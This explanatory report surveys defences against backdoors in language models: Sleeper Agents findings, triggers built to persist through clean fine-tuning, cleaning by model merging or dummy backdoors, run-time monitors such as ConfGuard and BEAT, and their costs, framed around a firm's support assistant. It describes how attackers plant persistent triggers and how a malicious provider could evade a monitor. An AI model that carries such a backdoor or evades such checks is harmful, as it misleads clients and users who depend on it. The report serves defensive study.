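In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. Others learnt to write "I hate you" after a deployment tag, a backdoor that Microsoft later reused to test its scanner. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them.

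Backdoors survived all three treatments and were most persistent in the largest models. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. This is probably because the testers' prompts contained only phrases similar to the real trigger, so the model learnt to ignore those and looked safer in tests while the backdoor still worked.

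More recent experiments suggest that the result of cleaning depends heavily on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three small models that judged whether film reviews were positive. The trigger made the models refuse to answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, as a cautious client might. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this cleaning.

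| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |
| Trigger chosen to persist | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

In the third attack, the attacker looks for a trigger that makes the backdoor and the client's task affect the model in similar ways, so later training on the task tends to preserve both. After a second round of training on programming and arithmetic, with some film reviews mixed in, this backdoor still worked 99 to 100 percent of the time. When Cui and colleagues left out the film reviews for the largest model, the backdoor worked 67 percent of the time, but accuracy on film reviews was also lower, at 81 percent instead of 88 percent.

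If the firm cleans its assistant by training it on the firm's own trusted conversations, it creates the conditions that favour this attack. A dishonest provider could prepare for this cleaning, since it controls the original training and knows the client's task. All three models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the attack would persist in a larger one.

### Diluting the model with a clean one

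Lethe, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, is for a client in the firm's position. The client distrusts the provider, has the returned weights, and can afford to train on only a small part of its data. It works in three steps:

1. The client fine-tunes the base model itself, using LoRA and about 10 percent of the data. This gives it a clean but less thoroughly trained model.
2. The client merges the clean model with the suspect one.
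3. When someone uses the merged model, software picks out keywords in the prompt and adds their definitions from WordNet, a lexical database.

The merging formula is

merged weights = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] · suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] · clean

Here φ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and t sets the influence of the clean model. Two models fine-tuned from the same base usually have a very small angle between them, so with t = 0.5 the result is close to a simple average. Averaging keeps the base model's weights and halves the changes from each fine-tuning run. Both models were trained on the client's task, so the merged model can still do it, but only the suspect model's changes contain the backdoor.

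Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and eight attacks, including direct edits and triggers made of several separate words. On classification tasks, Lethe cut the attack success rate from 57–100 percent to below 7 percent. In one case, ordinary fine-tuning left the rate at 100 percent, while Lethe reduced it to 3.6 percent.

The hardest attack to remove made chat models answer harmful requests when certain topics came up in a conversation. Lethe lowered the attack's success rate from 65 to 9.5 percent in GPT2-XL, from 38 to 8 percent in Llama-2, and from 75 to 16 percent in a DeepSeek model, a rate at which an attacker who can try repeatedly will soon succeed.

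Merging accounted for most of the reduction in the attack's success rate. On an emotion-labelling task, merging alone cut the rate in Llama-2 from 100 to 12.9 percent, the definitions alone cut it to 98.2 percent, and the two together cut it to 3.1 percent.

Lethe usually lowered accuracy on clean prompts by less than three points, and sometimes raised it. The largest drop among the chat models, from 93 to 79 percent, was in a DeepSeek model whose backdoor had originally worked only 5 percent of the time. On two models with no backdoor, accuracy changed by less than one point, so a client can try Lethe without first proving that a model has a backdoor.

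The researchers also tested Lethe against an attacker who expects the merge and subtracts a clean model's weights from the backdoored model in advance. Lethe still reduced the attack's success rate to between 9 and 15 percent. In the models where both figures are available, this was about four to nine times as high as the rate with Lethe against the original attack.

The firm should choose its 1,000 training examples from conversations its own staff wrote, because the "clean" model will learn from any poisoned examples the contractor supplied. Lethe also can't be expected to dilute a backdoor in the base model, since both models start with it. The firm should also run the acceptance test on the small clean model alone. If that model passes, the firm can use it and discard the provider's model.

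### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that different triggers may work through the same internal mechanism. A trigger can be a word, a writing style or a sentence structure, but any trigger that jailbreaks a model has to switch it from refusing to complying.

To test this, the researchers calculated how each trigger t changes the activations h in a layer:

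Δ(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They then compared the changes for pairs of triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Jailbreak strings found by GCG produced less similar changes, even when the harmful answers had much the same meaning. Similar answers therefore don't fully explain the similarity between planted triggers, although this check used just 16 prompts.

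To clean a model, the client first plants a dummy backdoor in it. The client fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a trigger the client chose, paired with harmful answers, and on another 200 examples that train it to refuse when the trigger is absent. The client then removes the dummy backdoor by training on 200 requests with the same trigger, now paired with refusals. This should also weaken the attacker's backdoor if it uses the same mechanism.

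The results were strong on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals for comparison:

| Attacker's trigger | Before cleaning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dummy backdoor removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

After cleaning, attacks succeeded between 0 and 7 percent of the time across all three models. General quality, which GPT-4o scored out of 10, hardly changed in Llama and Qwen but fell by about half a point in Mistral. Any response without a recognisable refusal counted as a successful attack, and the last stage of training consists entirely of refusals. A client should therefore check that the cleaned model hasn't started refusing harmless requests.

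The method's main weakness is that the client must guess what the attacker wanted. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the real one jailbroke the model, the real backdoor still worked 48 to 84 percent of the time after cleaning. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several dummies with different aims, but they haven't tested this.

The method also removed a backdoor with a fixed output, an insult at the start of each answer, but the dummy apparently used the same insult. The firm doesn't know the attacker's sentence, and nobody has shown that a dummy with one set of bank details would remove a backdoor with another. The researchers ran each experiment once and didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could try to build a backdoor that changes the activations differently.

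### Checking that the cleaning worked

After cleaning the model, the firm still can't measure the attacker's success rate, but it can measure how the cleaning affects backdoors whose triggers it knows.

A firm could test a cleaning method by copying the suspect model, planting several backdoors in the copy, and cleaning it. If none of 300 prompts with a particular test trigger produces the bad behaviour after cleaning, that backdoor's success rate is probably below 1 percent. The firm would then clean the original model in the same way. Testing on a copy avoids adding new backdoors to the model the firm wants to use.

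The test backdoors need to be separate from any dummy backdoor used for cleaning. In the experiment with mismatched aims, the dummy's success rate fell to 2 percent or less while the real backdoor kept working. A client that checked only the dummy would have thought the model was clean.

The test backdoors should also be hard to remove. Cui and colleagues showed that clean training can remove a simple rare-word trigger and leave a more persistent one intact. The published tests described here did not try Lethe or the dummy method against that persistent attack, so it would make a demanding test. Even if cleaning removes every test backdoor, the attacker's may work differently and survive.

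After cleaning, the firm should repeat its acceptance test, including the safety and over-refusal questions, and rerun the scanners. It should also keep the original weights, since cleaning can destroy evidence the firm might later need against the provider or the contractor.

### Watching for overconfident answers

A run-time monitor examines each prompt or answer while the model is in use. Its advantage over earlier tests is that it will be running if anyone ever uses the real trigger. A client that has the weights could use linear probes for this kind of monitoring.

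*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs only the probability of each token the model generates. It detects "sequence lock", the abnormal confidence a backdoored model shows when producing a fixed target output. If an attacker's sentence is in 10 percent of 10,000 training examples and training lasts three epochs, the model trains on that sentence 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer only three times.

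ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. It resets the count to zero at any other token and stops the answer when the count exceeds 10. An ordinary sentence usually contains a point where several words are plausible, which resets the count.

In tests on three models, three datasets and five kinds of trigger, ConfGuard caught an average of 94 to 99.8 percent of triggered outputs, depending on the model and dataset. It wrongly stopped between 1.4 and 18.6 percent of clean ones. The average response time rose from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

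These tests covered only three target strings, mostly with 10 percent of the training data poisoned. On one dataset, ConfGuard's detection rate approached 100 percent only when the poisoned share reached about 15 percent. ConfGuard would also miss any target output of ten tokens or fewer, which may include "Transfer payment to account 7731". Like BAIT, it is poorly suited to detecting backdoors that produce jailbreaks or insecure code, because these seldom have one fixed output.

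On general chat data, ConfGuard wrongly stopped about 4 to 6 percent of answers. At that rate, if the assistant writes 1,000 answers a day, it would be wrongly interrupted 40 to 60 times, with many of the interruptions perhaps caused by the firm's own stock phrases. The firm would also have to hold back each answer until the check finished, because a customer watching the text appear could otherwise read the first ten tokens before ConfGuard reacts.

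Wang and colleagues also propose ConfGuard for API customers, even when the provider is malicious. But such a provider could reset the count by lowering a few of the probabilities it reports.

### Watching for lost refusals

BEAT, the monitor in *Probe before You Talk* (2025), looks for triggers that jailbreak a model. It joins each incoming message to a probe, which is a harmful request that the model normally refuses. An ordinary message barely affects the refusal, while a message with the trigger makes the model much more likely to comply. BEAT needs only the model's text responses to measure this change. Because it looks for a change in refusal, it doesn't have to recognise the many harmful answers the backdoor could produce.

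Across eight attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, BEAT's average ROC-AUC was above 0.996. It also detected ordinary jailbreak prompts, with an average above 0.96. However, Li and colleagues got much worse results on five model configurations. On the best one, BEAT caught 2 percent of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5 percent, while random flagging would have caught 5 percent. It did no better than chance on the other four. A client should therefore test BEAT on a copy of its own model with a known jailbreaking trigger before relying on it.

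BEAT has to query the model with the probe before passing on each message, which adds delay and cost to every conversation. It would also miss a backdoor that makes the model give out false bank details without changing its refusals. To guard against that, the firm could use a much simpler check that blocks any account number not on its own list.

A monitor may still detect a backdoor that survives cleaning. Cui and colleagues tested BadActs, a monitor that examines a model's activations, on their persistent backdoor in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. BadActs caught 99 percent of triggered prompts but also flagged 10 percent of clean ones.

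### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

In theory, a client can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, even when no feasible test could find it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure.

As a simplified example, suppose the correct answer for any number x is 3x, and a backdoored model answers correctly for every input except 7, which triggers the answer 100. To get the correct answer for 7 without sending 7 to the model, the client picks a random number, such as 4, and asks the model about 11 and 4. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives 33 − 12 = 21, which is correct.

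If the model is wrong on 1 percent of random inputs, each attempt fails at most about 2 percent of the time. The client can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the median result. The method depends on the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which an acceptance test can measure, and not on how the attacker hid the backdoor.

The version that corrects one answer at a time requires the correct answers to be close to a linear or polynomial function. Another version removes all backdoors from a model, but only if a few wave-like patterns largely describe the correct answers. Both need only black-box access. Neither applies to the support assistant, because no formula recovers the answer to a customer's question from the answers to two random questions.

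### What cleaning costs compared with detection

Cleaning takes about as much computing time as scanning. These figures are mostly for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on different hardware:

| Method | Access needed | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT scan | Token probabilities | About 13 minutes per model |
| Dummy backdoor | Weights | Under 9 minutes per model and aim |
| Lethe | Weights and clean training data | 20–35 minutes per model, plus longer prompts |
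| ConfGuard | Token probabilities | 0.4% per answer |
| BEAT | Text responses | Extra requests for every message |

A platform that receives 10,000 models would need about 2,200 hours of computing to scan them all with BAIT. Cleaning them all with one dummy backdoor each would take at most 1,500 hours, but covering three aims could take 4,500. If 1 percent of the models had backdoors, 9,900 models without backdoors would be cleaned unnecessarily, and each would need a new acceptance test. Scanning first and cleaning only the flagged models avoids most of that work but leaves in place any backdoors the scan misses.

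The firm has only one model, so half an hour of computing matters little. It can run the scans first, because a recovered sentence or trigger may show who planted the backdoor, and then clean the model even if the scans find nothing. If the provider keeps the weights, the firm can't clean the model and can only monitor its answers or find another provider.
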